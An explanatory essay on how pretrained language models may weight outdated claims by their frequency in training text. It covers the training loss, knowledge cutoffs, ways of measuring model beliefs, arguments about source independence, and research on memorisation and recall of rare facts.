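# Frequency-weighted beliefs and outdated norms in pretrained language models

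## What a language model learns from its texts, and what counts as its belief

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Given the opening of a sentence, it computes how likely each continuation is. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini write their answers by repeatedly drawing on those probabilities. The model learns them from an enormous body of existing text, much of it from the web. People wrote that text over many years, and some of it is no longer accepted because agencies revised safety advice, researchers overturned findings or attitudes changed. The older version of a claim may have been copied for decades, and its replacement for only a year or two. Whether models therefore favour the common version over a newer or rarer one is an empirical question, and it is easy to get wrong because several different things can happen between a text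 and an answer.

### Predicting the next token

Language models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) puts the usual vocabulary at roughly ten thousand to a hundred thousand tokens. At each step, the network takes in the tokens so far (the context), computes a score for each token in the vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. A separate step then picks a token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats.

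In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model practises this on real text. The developer compares the model's probabilities with the token that in fact came next and measures the misfit with the cross-entropy loss:

$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_\theta(w_k \mid c_k)$$

K is the number of tokens in the training text, $w_k$ is the token at place k, and $c_k$ is the context before it. θ stands for the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had 175 billion of them. The loss is the sum of minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that occurred. A token given a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, one given 0.5 adds 0.7, and one given 0.01 adds 4.6. Each training step uses a small random batch of passages to calculate which way to move each parameter to lower the loss, then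 moves it slightly in that direction.

The sum runs over occurrences, so a sentence that appears a thousand times in the corpus is counted a thousand times. Aboulalaâ shows that lowering this loss amounts to fitting the next-token probabilities for all contexts at once, with each context weighted by how often it occurs. If the same context continues in different ways, the best fit gives each continuation a probability equal to its share of the occurrences, which is the root of frequency matching. Nothing in the formula refers to the world, so high probability means "typical, not correct", in Aboulalaâ's words. A sentence from a retracted paper counts as much as a sentence from the retraction.

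A language model generalizes beyond the sentences in its training corpus. A simple tally of those sentences would give probability zero to any other sentence, including nearly every sentence anyone will ever write. Neural networks generalize because they map contexts with similar continuations to similar internal states, so what they learn from one wording carries over to others. A correction that appears in only a few places can therefore affect answers to questions worded quite differently, but so can the claim it replaced.

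### The corpus and its end date

Few developers disclose their models' training data. The Allen Institute for AI is an exception. It released every stage of two *Olmo 3* models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, including the data (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025). The models were pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens from a cleaned pool of about 9 trillion. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a Japanese model, gives a target of about 20 trillion tokens for the first training phase alone.

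The web contains a lot of duplicate text, which developers try to remove because it tends to make models worse. Ettinger and colleagues built new tools to do this across trillions of tokens. They then deliberately put some repetition back by sampling high-quality documents more often. So the number of times people published a claim, the number of times it appears in the corpus, and the number of times the model is trained on it are three different numbers. Anyone who says that a model follows "the frequency" of a view has to say which one they mean.

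Removing duplicates should reduce the influence of an old claim that spread by copying, but it does little about one that many people put in their own words. It also misses many copies. *Dated Data* (2024) found that dumps from Common Crawl, the public web archive behind most training corpora, often contain several versions of the same document, such as a Wikipedia article at different dates. The usual filters often fail to remove these versions, including the outdated ones.

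The knowledge cutoff is the stated date after which the training corpus contains no text. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the reference page for a model released on 1 September 2026, gives one date for the end of the training data and another for the point up to which users can best depend on what the model has learned. Both fall in June 2026 for this model, but they can differ because people keep writing about an event long after it happens.

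Stated cutoff dates are also imprecise. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that developers define "cutoff" differently. Some dates cover only pretraining, although later user ratings can add a little newer information, and the data can extend up to a few months past the stated date. A cutoff is therefore good evidence, but not proof, of whether a correction could have been in a model's training data.

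### Base models and assistants

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. If the text is a question, the continuation may well be another question. Post-training uses chosen examples, ratings or rewards to turn the base model into an assistant. Ettinger and colleagues trained their base model first on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, then with rewards for answers that could be checked. One line of their models reasons at length before answering, and another answers directly. Pretraining and post-training can overlap, as the last part of their base training already included instructions and worked reasoning.

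Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the pretraining loss pushes base models towards calibration, meaning roughly that outcomes the model gives a 70% probability occur about 70% of the time. Post-training can undo this. Aboulalaâ points out that this calibration concerns the next token, not the truth of a claim. The distinction matters a great deal for outdated views, because a base model that gives 80% to an obsolete answer may accurately reflect what people have written and still be wrong about the world.

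Post-training can shift such probabilities a long way. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared nine models' answer probabilities with the public's answers to 1,498 questions from US opinion surveys. Models tuned on human feedback differed markedly from base models, leaning more towards the views of liberal, educated and wealthy respondents. One of them, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, assigned more than 99% probability to approval of Joe Biden, far from the spread of opinion among Americans. If an assistant gives a dated answer, then, the frequency of that answer in the corpus is only one possible cause, and checking it requires looking at the base model too.

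### What "belief" means for a model

Here, "belief" means a model's stable tendency to answer and act as if a claim were true. This does not imply that the model has conscious beliefs or subjective experience. Researchers who use the word usually make the same reservation. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021), an early paper on how to detect and change such tendencies, acknowledges that models may not have beliefs in the sense that people do, and Santurkar and colleagues state in a footnote that they do not view models as having opinions of their own.

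Experiments can test whether the word is useful even in this thin sense. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave nine models 500 cases in each of three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the werewolf in transcripts of a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case they asked for 16 outputs, including a plain probability, a yes-or-no decision, and bets at various odds. They then used some of the outputs to infer a supposed degree of belief for each case, and used that number to predict the rest. This worked well for the most capable models. The predictions put pairs of cases in the right order about 80 to 95% of the time, and one plain request for a probability did over 90% as well as all the other answers together. Weak models were much less coherent, and often demanded more certainty when the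 same decision was presented as a bet.

None of these questions concerned outdated claims, so models may not be equally coherent about those. The probabilities a model states can also depend on the reasoning it writes before answering. In the two models that Smolin and Wilder examined for this, about half of the variation in the stated probabilities for a case came from which reasoning the model happened to write.

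### Three ways to measure it

The most direct measure of a model's belief is the probability it gives to competing answers. For a multiple-choice question, researchers can compare the probabilities of "A", "B" and so on, as Santurkar and colleagues did. For a free answer, they can multiply the probabilities of its tokens. This shows how close the answers are in probability, which a single written answer doesn't show. But it can mislead when an answer can be written in several ways ("NYC", "New York City"), because its probability is split among them.

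Another measure of a model's belief is the answer it gives consistently across different wordings of a question. The answer to a single wording is weak evidence, at least with small models. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) describes a test in which a 3-billion-parameter Llama model had to count repeated tokens. Of five wordings of the same instruction, one produced 14, two produced 8, and two produced the correct answer, 10.

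The remaining measure uses a network's internal activations, the long lists of numbers it computes while processing text. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to read information off these activations. There is no settled view of what should count as a belief in them. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes conditions that an internal state would have to meet to be belief-like.

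The measures can disagree badly. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked Google's Gemma 2 9B which company produces the Volvo B58. It is a bus, made by Volvo Buses, but "B58" is also the name of a BMW engine. They recorded how likely the model was to write each answer, how likely it was to reply "True" when asked whether the answer was right, and how a probe of its activations scored it:

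| Answer | Probability of writing it | Probability of "True" on checking | Probe score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BMW (wrong) | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group (wrong) | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |

The model never wrote "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts, yet the probe of its activations ranked that answer first. Judged by its outputs alone, the model would seem never to have learned the fact. Across about 1,700 questions and three models, the probe ranked right answers above wrong ones better than any measure based on output probabilities, by 40% on average, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. The models were small (7 to 9 billion parameters), and each question had only one wording. A probe also shows only that information can be recovered from the activations, not that the network uses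 it when it writes.

People who consult an assistant are mainly affected by its default answer, the one it gives when the question names no date, source or point of view. The other measures help explain that answer, in particular by showing whether the model lacks a newer claim or has learned it but still answers with the older one.

### Unseen and outweighed corrections

Suppose a café moves from Mill Street to Station Road. A hundred old reviews, listings and blog posts give the Mill Street address, and three recent ones give the Station Road address. "The café is on Mill Street" is now a superseded claim, which is one that people rightly accepted and have since replaced. The new address is a correction because it replaces the old one for a stated reason, the café's move.

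A model whose corpus ends before the move will send people to Mill Street however it weighs its texts, because the correction is unseen. If the corpus contains all 103 texts, including the three notices of the move, and the model still answers "Mill Street", the correction is outweighed. An unseen correction calls for newer text, supplied either in training or with the question. When a correction is outweighed, the corpus already contains the newer text, and adding a fourth notice may change little.

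The model gives the same wrong address whether the correction was missing from its corpus or present but outweighed, so the default answer cannot distinguish the two failures. If the developer has published the corpus, one can search it for the correction. Otherwise, one can ask the model in other ways ("Did the café ever move?") or probe its activations. Even if the correction was present, calling it "outweighed" does not explain why the model gives the old address. The hundred old texts may have had more influence simply because there were more of them, the model may have retained nothing from the three brief notices, or post-training may have interfered.

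Suppose instead that the café stays put and the neighbourhood comes to prefer the bakery opposite. A model that still recommends the café is out of date, but nobody has shown the old preference to be mistaken. The difference between correcting a mistake and changing an opinion is obvious with addresses, but when a moral norm changes, people often dispute which of the two has happened.

### Where the worry came from

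The best-known early statement of the problem is about norms. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) warned of "value-lock", in which technology built on language models "reifies older, less-inclusive understandings". They argued that social movements deliberately produce new language and new ways of framing events, which a model with a fixed corpus would miss. Their main example is Black Lives Matter. As the movement grew, Wikipedia's coverage of shootings of Black people increased and appeared faster, and editors created and updated articles about earlier incidents. Movements that the press ignores, or covers only when a protest turns violent, would hardly appear in the corpus at all.

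The passage combines both kinds of failure. Static data leads to unseen corrections, while new framings that get "lost in the big-ness of data" are outweighed ones. The point about static data has held up less well. Bender and colleagues thought that even large corporations could probably not afford to retrain often enough to keep up, and that lighter retraining would need carefully chosen texts. In September 2026 Anthropic listed current models with cutoffs in January, May and June of that year. However, frequent updates alone don't help when a new view is in the corpus but outnumbered.

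The warning is weak evidence. The Wikipedia research concerns what editors wrote, and Bender and colleagues did not test whether any model gave older views more often than newer ones, or whether the balance of texts was the reason. The term "less-inclusive" also assumes that the newer norm is better, which may be right in their example but is not true of every change in attitudes. The idea later reappeared on an internet forum as "chronostasis", the condition of a model frozen at the time of its training text, with repealed laws, misused slang and gender stereotypes as its supposed symptoms. That version also lacked measurements, and it grouped events after the cutoff, which no model could have learned from its corpus, with old attitudes that survive alongside newer ones.

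## What weighting by frequency means, and when it is a mistake

Neither the warning about value-lock nor the talk of chronostasis was precise enough to test. A testable version needs a question with two competing answers, an old one and a correction, both present in the training text. The hypothesis is that a pretrained model gives each answer a probability equal to its share of the relevant text:

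$$P(\text{old} \mid q) = \frac{n_{\text{old}}(q)}{n_{\text{old}}(q) + n_{\text{new}}(q)}$$

Here q is the question, and each n(q) is the number of times that answer appears in the training text in contexts like q. If frequency matching holds, a correction is weighted only by how often it appears, with no extra weight for being a correction. A weaker version is only that, other things being equal, the model gives an answer a higher probability the more often it appears in the corpus. Under either version, enough old text will outweigh a correction that is also in the training text.

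### Why matching gives the lowest loss

Suppose 1,000 documents state how many minutes to boil a certain bean. The official figure used to be ten. Then tests showed that ten minutes left some of a toxin in the bean, and the food agency raised the figure to thirty. In the corpus, 700 documents give "ten" and 300 give "thirty". To keep the sums simple, let each figure be a single token and let the documents be otherwise alike. If the model gives "ten" the probability p, its average loss on these documents is

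$$L(p) = -0.7 \log p - 0.3 \log(1-p)$$

The loss is 0.69 at p = 0.5, 0.76 at p = 0.9, and 0.61 at p = 0.7, which is its minimum. A model that favoured the correction and assigned a probability of 0.7 to "thirty" would have a loss of 0.95.

Training reaches 0.7 because the updates from the two kinds of document cancel there. If p is the probability the model gives "ten", each "ten" document raises the score of "ten" in proportion to 1 − p, and each "thirty" document lowers it in proportion to p. At p = 0.5, the 700 increases far outweigh the 300 decreases, so p rises. At p = 0.7 they balance, because 700 × 0.3 and 300 × 0.7 both equal 210.

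The result holds for any number of answers. Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020), in *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*, split the loss for a context into two parts. The first is the entropy of the text, the unpredictability that no model can remove. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the text's and is zero only when the two are equal. Statisticians call a score strictly proper if its only optimum is the true distribution of the data (*Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, 2024). Replacing the logarithm with another such score would therefore leave the target at 0.7.

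Real models only approximate the training distribution. Kalai and colleagues note that an exact match would take a prohibitive amount of data. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (Zucchet, Lee and Linderman, 2026) shows that networks need more capacity and more training steps to learn a context with many possible continuations than one with a single continuation. The added difficulty should be modest when two answers compete, though, because a 70–30 split is equivalent to only about 1.8 equally likely continuations on the paper's measure. *Where Knowledge Collides* (Pham, Borkakoty and Hou, 2026) reports that GPT-2 XL spread its probability over competing answers when trained on two conflicting biographies of the same invented people, but became almost certain when trained on only one biography per person. That fits frequency matching but doesn't show that the probabilities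 equalled each answer's share of the training texts.

### From probabilities to answers

A model that gives "ten" a probability of 0.7 may answer "ten" more than 70% of the time, or less, depending on how the software picks a token from the probabilities. The usual control is the temperature, T. As *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) describes, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. At T = 0.5, this squares 0.7 and 0.3 to get 0.49 and 0.09, and rescaling gives "ten" a probability of about 0.84. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token.

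| Way of choosing | Share of answers that give "ten" |
| --- | --- |
| Temperature 2 | 0.60 |
| Temperature 1 (probabilities unchanged) | 0.70 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.84 |
| Temperature 0.2 | 0.99 |
| Greedy decoding | 1.00 |

*On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence in Intelligent Tutoring* (2026) points out that none of these settings alters what the model has learned. They do affect the answer a user gets about beans. Greedy decoding would give "ten" every time even if the documents split 510 to 490, and the user would see no sign that 490 documents disagreed. A model whose probabilities match the corpus can therefore give completely one-sided answers, so such answers are poor evidence that the corpus itself was one-sided.

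### How a cue in the question changes the count

The definition covers only "contexts like q". Saunshi and colleagues' result applies to each context separately, so the model matches frequencies in text that resembles the question. Frequencies in the whole corpus matter only when the question doesn't indicate which part to draw on.

Suppose 500 of the bean documents predate the revision, and all of them give "ten". Of the 500 later ones, 200 still give "ten" and 300 give "thirty". A question with no date draws on both halves, so "ten" gets a probability of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. A question that mentions a year after the revision draws on the later half, so "thirty" gets 0.6. If 100 of the later documents are articles in food-science journals, and 95 of those give "thirty", a prompt in the style of such an article should get "thirty" with a probability of 0.95.

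The same parameters produce all three results. The model has learned the correction and can give it with confidence, but it gives the old answer by default because a cook's plain question looks more like a recipe page than a journal article. If a cue brings out the new answer, the training data included the correction, but the old advice outweighed it. Asking "What is the current advice?" may work less well than naming a year, since people who wrote about beans before the revision also called their advice current. Naming a year can help only if the model can tell from the content or wording of the training text when it was written.

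### Four things that "common" can mean

So far we have counted each document once, and the documents have been alike. In practice, when people call a view common, they may be counting any of four things.

The loss counts mentions, the number of times a claim appears in training. A bean recipe that says "boil for ten minutes" in its introduction, method and closing tips contributes three mentions, although the model learns less from the later ones because it can predict them from the first. A count of documents would include that page once. A count of independent sources might not include it at all, if the writer took the figure from a cookbook already counted. A count of the people who hold the view could differ from all of these, because most people who boil beans never write about them, while a single enthusiast may publish a hundred posts.

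These counts can diverge in favour of either answer. An old cookbook may have been copied 700 times, but all 300 documents that give the new figure may equally come from one food agency press release. You can't tell how many people checked either figure by removing duplicates. The number of independent sources matters most for judging which answer is true.

### When it makes sense to count

The classic argument for trusting a majority is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If each member of a group has the same chance, above one half, of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their errors are independent, then the majority's chance of being right rises toward certainty as the group grows. When each member is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time in a group of three, 84% in a group of five, and 92% in a group of eleven.

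Independence is the hard condition to satisfy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that shared evidence, a shared method or a shared way of framing the problem can lead people into the same mistake even if they never influence each other. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, say that independence requires the fact in question to be the latest common cause of all the votes. In a courtroom, the latest common cause is often the evidence presented, and adding jurors does not correct for misleading evidence. Similarly, a thousand authors who all read the same flawed study of beans give the reader only one study's worth of evidence.

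Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, a paper on how a layperson should choose between rival authorities, worked out what a second opinion is worth. Take two people, X and Y, who both believe a claim H. How far their agreement should raise the odds on H depends on a likelihood ratio, the probability of seeing that agreement if H is true divided by its probability if H is false. The ratio is a product:

$$\frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \text{not } H)}$$

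Here X and Y stand for each person's belief in H. If Y follows X blindly, as a guru's disciple might, both probabilities in the second fraction are 1, and Y's opinion adds no evidence. The fraction is also 1 if Y is what Goldman calls a "non-discriminating reflector", such as someone who repeats X's opinion 40% of the time whether it is true or false. Y's opinion adds evidence only if Y would be less likely to agree with X when H is false, either because Y reached H by a separate route or because Y examined X's reasons and could have rejected them. A small group of independent, reliable people can therefore provide stronger evidence than a large group of followers.

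John Pollock suggested to Goldman that someone who knows nothing about where opinions came from can reasonably assume they are independent, in which case it would also be reasonable to count how many people hold each one. Goldman disagreed, because people working in the same field so often share influences. The same question arises for a model trained on web pages of unknown origin, and copying on the web is common enough to make Pollock's default assumption look unsafe.

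Other philosophers think Goldman's principle goes too far. Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, denies that it holds in general, and Jennifer Lackey argued in 2013 that dependent opinions often add support. Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, sets out Lackey's case with the example of Chad, who copies Beth's answer in a logic exam. If Chad checked the answer before copying it, or at least satisfied himself that Beth was good at logic, his agreement seems to add some support. If he copied blindly, it adds none, but Lackey attributes this to his irrationality rather than his dependence.

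Barnett replies that a second opinion adds nothing when one could have predicted it with certainty from the first. By this test, a careful copyist's agreement can still be evidence. If Chad copies Beth's answer whenever it is right but only half the time when it is wrong, his agreement doubles the odds that she is right. The test also covers cases without any copying. Suppose millions of people judge the sex of a chicken by its strut, using a rule that is right 90% of the time, and one person uses a different, equally reliable rule based on its head movements. If the millions disagree with the one, each side is equally likely to be right, because anyone who knew one of the millions' answers could have predicted the rest. Similarly, cooks who independently conclude that ten minutes is enough because the beans are soft by then are all relying on one test, and softness may have nothing to do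 with the toxin.

### Nine hundred copies against five sources

Counting documents can give a very different result from counting sources. Suppose now that 900 documents recommend ten minutes, all copied from one cookbook, and 100 recommend thirty, drawing on five laboratories that tested the bean independently. The cookbook and each laboratory have a 70% chance of supporting the right answer, whichever answer that is. Before looking at any of these sources, a reader thinks the two answers are equally likely.

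Each independent source multiplies the odds on its answer by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3. The cookbook does this once for "ten", and the laboratories do it five times for "thirty". The net odds in favour of thirty minutes are

$$\left(\frac{7}{3}\right)^{5-1} = \left(\frac{7}{3}\right)^{4} \approx 30 \text{ to } 1$$

which corresponds to a probability of about 97%. Someone who mistook every document for an independent source would calculate (7/3)⁹⁰⁰⁻¹⁰⁰ instead, and would conclude that ten minutes was right with odds of more than 10²⁹⁴ to 1.

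Frequency matching gives neither number. It gives "ten" a probability of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1. This is the probability that a document drawn at random from the pile recommends "ten", not the probability that "ten" is right. An answer's share of the text matches the confidence it deserves only by coincidence, and it can be too low as well as too high. If the earlier 700 and 300 documents had all been independent and 70% reliable, the odds on the majority answer would have been (7/3)⁴⁰⁰ to 1, and a probability of 0.7 would have been far too low.

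The 30 to 1 odds depend on the assumptions. The cookbook alone would balance the five laboratories if it were 98.6% reliable. If the laboratories all used the same faulty test, they would count as one source and the odds would be even. Lackey's careful copyists could also reverse the result. Suppose each of the 899 people who repeated the claim after the first had a 99% chance of passing it on if it was true and a 98% chance if it was false. If they checked independently, together they would multiply the odds for ten minutes by about 9,200, bringing them to about 310 to 1. But this calculation is fair only if we know that people who rejected the claim would have left some trace, and on the web, someone who doubts a recipe usually just doesn't repost it.

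### What a reasoned correction adds

Another copy of the old recipe is very different evidence from a document explaining that cooks used to boil the bean for ten minutes, that tests then found toxin remaining, and that thirty minutes removes it. A frequency count still treats each as one document.

A copyist would probably have repeated "ten minutes" whether or not it was safe, so the extra copy barely changes the odds. Whoever wrote the correction knew the old figure and the reason for doubting it. Suppose people in this position reject a wrong figure 60% of the time and a right one 5% of the time. Then one correction multiplies the odds against the old figure by 12, nearly as much as three independent sources that are each 70% reliable. This is Goldman's point about examining reasons, applied to someone who examined them and disagreed. It also explains why the 500 documents from before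 the revision are not 500 votes against the correction. The people who wrote them could not have considered tests that nobody had yet done.

Corrections usually repeat the claim they reject, which is a problem for any method that relies on counting. A crude tally of pages that mention the bean and "ten minutes" together would count this correction as support for the old answer. A language model, however, predicts words in context and can learn that "used to" changes what follows. Experiments are needed to show how well that learning carries over to a plain question.

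A claim should not win just because it is the newest. The latest article may report a preliminary result that nobody can repeat, and promoters of quack remedies also like to explain why the old advice was wrong. With the numbers used above, one new report loses to five independent older ones by 30 to 1. Boiling affects the toxin today just as it did fifty years ago, so a later date supports a claim about the bean only to the extent that the later author had more or better evidence.

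Frequency is a poor guide when the world has changed. When a café moves, every old listing may have been accurate at the time, but one reliable notice of the move outweighs them all. Similarly, the latest valid decree determines a legal speed limit. If a model treated every disagreement like the one about the bean, it would keep giving the café's old address on Mill Street, but if it always favored the newest claim, it would adopt passing fashions. Moral views are harder to handle because the jury theorem applies only where some fact makes an answer correct, and people dispute whether moral questions have such facts.

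### What would count for and against the hypothesis

The most direct test is to build corpora that differ only in the proportion of old and new answers, train a base model on each, and measure the probability it gives each answer. Exact matching predicts a probability of 0.7 for an answer with a 70% share and 0.9 for one with a 90% share, even when the minority documents are labelled as corrections and give reasons. The weaker version predicts only that the probability rises with the share. If the answers in clearly marked corrections consistently got much more probability than their share, exact matching would be false. If those answers became the default however many old documents one added, that would be evidence against the weaker version too.

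Another test is to add either 100 near-duplicates of one recipe or 100 recipes that cooks developed separately. If influence depends on the number of mentions, both additions should change the model by about the same amount. A model that gave the duplicates less weight would be closer to what Goldman recommends.

For models already in use, the most informative finding would be a base model that gives the old answer to a plain question and the new answer when a cue suggests the text was written later. If no cue or rewording produces the new answer, frequency matching is not the explanation. The correction may be missing from the training data, or the model may have failed to learn it. If the base model favours the new answer and only the assistant gives the old one, post-training is the cause. A correlation between a claim's popularity and a model's answers would be weak evidence of frequency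 matching, because popular claims also tend to be older and are often true.

The method of measurement can create a false result in either direction. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) examines the common practice of comparing the probability of one correct answer with that of one wrong answer. Suppose half the texts give the right answer in a single form and the other half are split evenly among N forms of wrong answer. A model that only matches frequencies gives the right answer a probability of 0.5 and each wrong one 0.5/N, so the right answer wins every comparison. Krestnikov therefore added up the probabilities of all the wrong forms, so that such a model would score exactly 50%. In models of 86 million parameters, the correct answer won 87% of the one-to-one comparisons but had only 59% of the total probability.

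The same problem can hide an outdated majority. If 700 documents give the old advice in seven equally common wordings and 300 give the new advice in a single wording, the new wording is the most likely single answer, with a probability of 0.3 against 0.1 for each old wording. Greedy decoding could then give the new advice every time, even though the model still puts 70% of its probability on the old advice.

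## How repetition and popularity shape what a model recalls

Researchers who study frequency and recall usually count how often a subject or fact appears in a corpus, then check whether the model can recall it. This measures the effect of coverage, the amount of text about a subject. They seldom compare rival answers, but the frequency-matching hypothesis is about each answer's share of that text.

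A claim's share of the documents on a topic can vary independently of how many documents there are. If ten documents discuss the toxic bean, and seven give "ten minutes" while three give "thirty", frequency matching predicts a probability of 0.7 for "ten". It predicts the same probability if 700 documents give "ten" and 300 give "thirty". But a model trained on only ten such documents may have learned neither figure, and will then answer from what it has learned about other beans. More coverage makes the model more likely to learn both figures, without favouring either.

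Coverage could still favor an old claim more than frequency matching predicts. If a model needed fifty mentions to learn a claim, a correction with thirty mentions would have no influence against an old claim with seventy, even though it makes up 30% of the mentions. How likely this is depends on how steeply recall rises with repetition. There is good evidence on that, but nearly all of it comes from facts with only one serious answer, so it can't show what happens when a second answer competes.

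### Word-for-word recall

The simplest kind of recall is reciting a passage exactly. Carlini, Lee and colleagues tested this in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) using GPT-Neo, a family of open models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, trained on a public corpus called the Pile. They sorted passages of up to 500 tokens by how many times each appeared in the Pile, then gave the models all but the last 50 tokens (about 25 words) of each passage. They counted a passage as memorized if the model produced those 50 tokens exactly under greedy decoding.

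Carlini and colleagues measured how often language models recited passages that appeared between 2 and 900 times in their training data. Each doubling of the number of copies added roughly the same amount to the fraction of passages recited, and a tenfold increase in model size added 19 percentage points. Some text is so predictable that any model could complete it, so they gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which was trained on a different corpus. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, compared with 40% for the GPT-Neo model of similar size.

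Longer prompts also increased recall. The largest model recited 33% of the passages after a prompt of 50 tokens and 65% after 450. A model may therefore reproduce memorized text only when a prompt resembles the source closely enough, so failure to produce a correction is weak evidence that the model never learned it.

Removing duplicates had a limited effect. A model trained on a web corpus with repeated 50-token strings removed reproduced 1.2% of the passages that had originally appeared fewer than 35 times, compared with 3.6% for a model trained on the full corpus. Deduplication made no difference for passages with more than about 100 copies, probably because the filter missed many near-copies. An old cookbook copied by 700 sites is the sort of text that would remain in the corpus after filtering.

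One check bears more directly on rival texts, because the same opening can continue differently in different documents. For passages with 100 copies, 15.8% of the outputs matched the ending that Carlini and colleagues were looking for, but 32.6% matched some ending that followed the same opening somewhere in the corpus. About half of the matching outputs were therefore alternative endings. The comparison doesn't account for how common each ending was, so it doesn't show whether the model usually produced the more common one. A model that can recite an old recipe may also give the new boiling time when someone simply asks for it.

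### Facts about obscure subjects

A model can learn a fact from many differently worded texts without memorizing any of them. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the documents that mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about the city where Dante was born. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when its corpus held around ten such documents, and more than 55% when it held 10,000.

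The counts were rough, since only a third of the 300 documents the researchers sampled and read contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant. The relationship was still strong, and it appeared in several model families. Collecting more web text would probably not help much, because mostly the same facts were rare in all five corpora the researchers examined (rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97). A correction that is hard to find in one corpus may well be hard to find in the others.

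For *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022), Mallen, Asai and colleagues tested ten models on 14,000 questions they had written about people, places and works. They measured each subject's popularity by the monthly views of its Wikipedia page, a stand-in for how much the web discusses it. The models did better on popular subjects, and the correlation was strongest in the largest models. Scale mostly helped with subjects that were already well known. On the 4,000 least popular subjects, GPT-3 got 19% right and a model with 20 billion parameters got 16%.

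Those models are now four years old, and current ones recall far more. But *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a review by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), concludes that models still fail on rare facts even though scaling has raised average performance.

None of this shows that models favour common claims over rare ones that contradict them. Few documents deny that Dante was born in Florence, and a model that gets his birthplace wrong has usually failed to learn or retrieve it. Mallen and colleagues found that for questions with few possible answers, such as the colour of an object, models often gave the most common answer of that type, such as red. This suggests that when a model lacks a fact about one subject, it can fall back on an answer that is common across many subjects.

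### Learning and forgetting during training

Page views and shared mentions are crude measures. For *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) labelled about 400 million mentions of people, places and things in English Wikipedia, including indirect ones such as "the team" for the Buffalo Bills. They trained 12 models with up to a billion parameters on this text and saved thousands of intermediate versions. Anyone can therefore look up which facts had appeared in a model's training data by any point in training. The number of passages that mention both a question's subject and its answer predicted recall better than page views or the number of passages that mention either one.

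Frequency still left much of the model's recall unexplained. Gottesman and colleagues compared versions of their largest model 20,000 training steps apart and counted the facts it had started or stopped getting right. The model learned common facts more often than rare ones, but it also forgot them more often. It forgot 5.2% of the facts that had appeared more than 1,000 times and learned 8% of those that had appeared ten times or fewer. It learned more in the last 20,000 steps than in any earlier interval, even though each step changed its parameters least then. A model may therefore retain a correction it has seen only a few times and forget an old claim it has seen thousands of times.

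Explicit naming also seems to help recall. Among very common facts, those the model got right had more often appeared in passages that named both the subject and the answer, instead of using "he" or "the 47th president". Gottesman and colleagues did not rewrite the passages to test whether explicit naming caused the better recall. If it did, a correction that mentions "the previous advice" without stating it might teach a model less than one that states both the old and new figures.

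Another of their experiments, which bears more directly on old claims, put a false statement before a question, as in "The capital of France is Rome. The capital of France is", and tested whether the model continued with "Rome". The model was most likely to repeat the false answer when the subject and the true answer had seldom appeared together in training. Early in training it repeated the false answer 58 to 78% of the time, but after about one pass through the corpus it became much less likely to do so when the true answer was strongly associated with the subject. Repetition therefore made an answer harder to override, at least in a model with a billion parameters. However, the training text seldom contradicted the true answers. Gottesman and colleagues chose a snapshot of Wikipedia partly for that reason.

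### Familiar names as a fallback

A model's reliance on frequency can also change as it learns. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. France appears about 212 million times in the corpus they used and Brazil 67 million times, so a model that picks the more frequently mentioned country will get this wrong. The habit has some basis, because texts mention larger countries more often (the correlation between the logarithms of area and mentions is 0.62).

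Researchers trained small models, with 163 million parameters, on ordinary text mixed with varying amounts of correctly solved area comparisons. At each saved version, they checked whether the model's choices were best predicted by which name was more frequent, the position of a name in the question, or the right answer. When solved comparisons made up 0.1% of the text, the best predictor was first frequency, then position, then the right answer. The preference for frequent names peaked at around step 200 and had faded by step 1,000. With 0.01% or less, the models never learned to compare areas and settled into choosing by position. With 1%, they moved directly from choosing the more frequent name to choosing the right answer.

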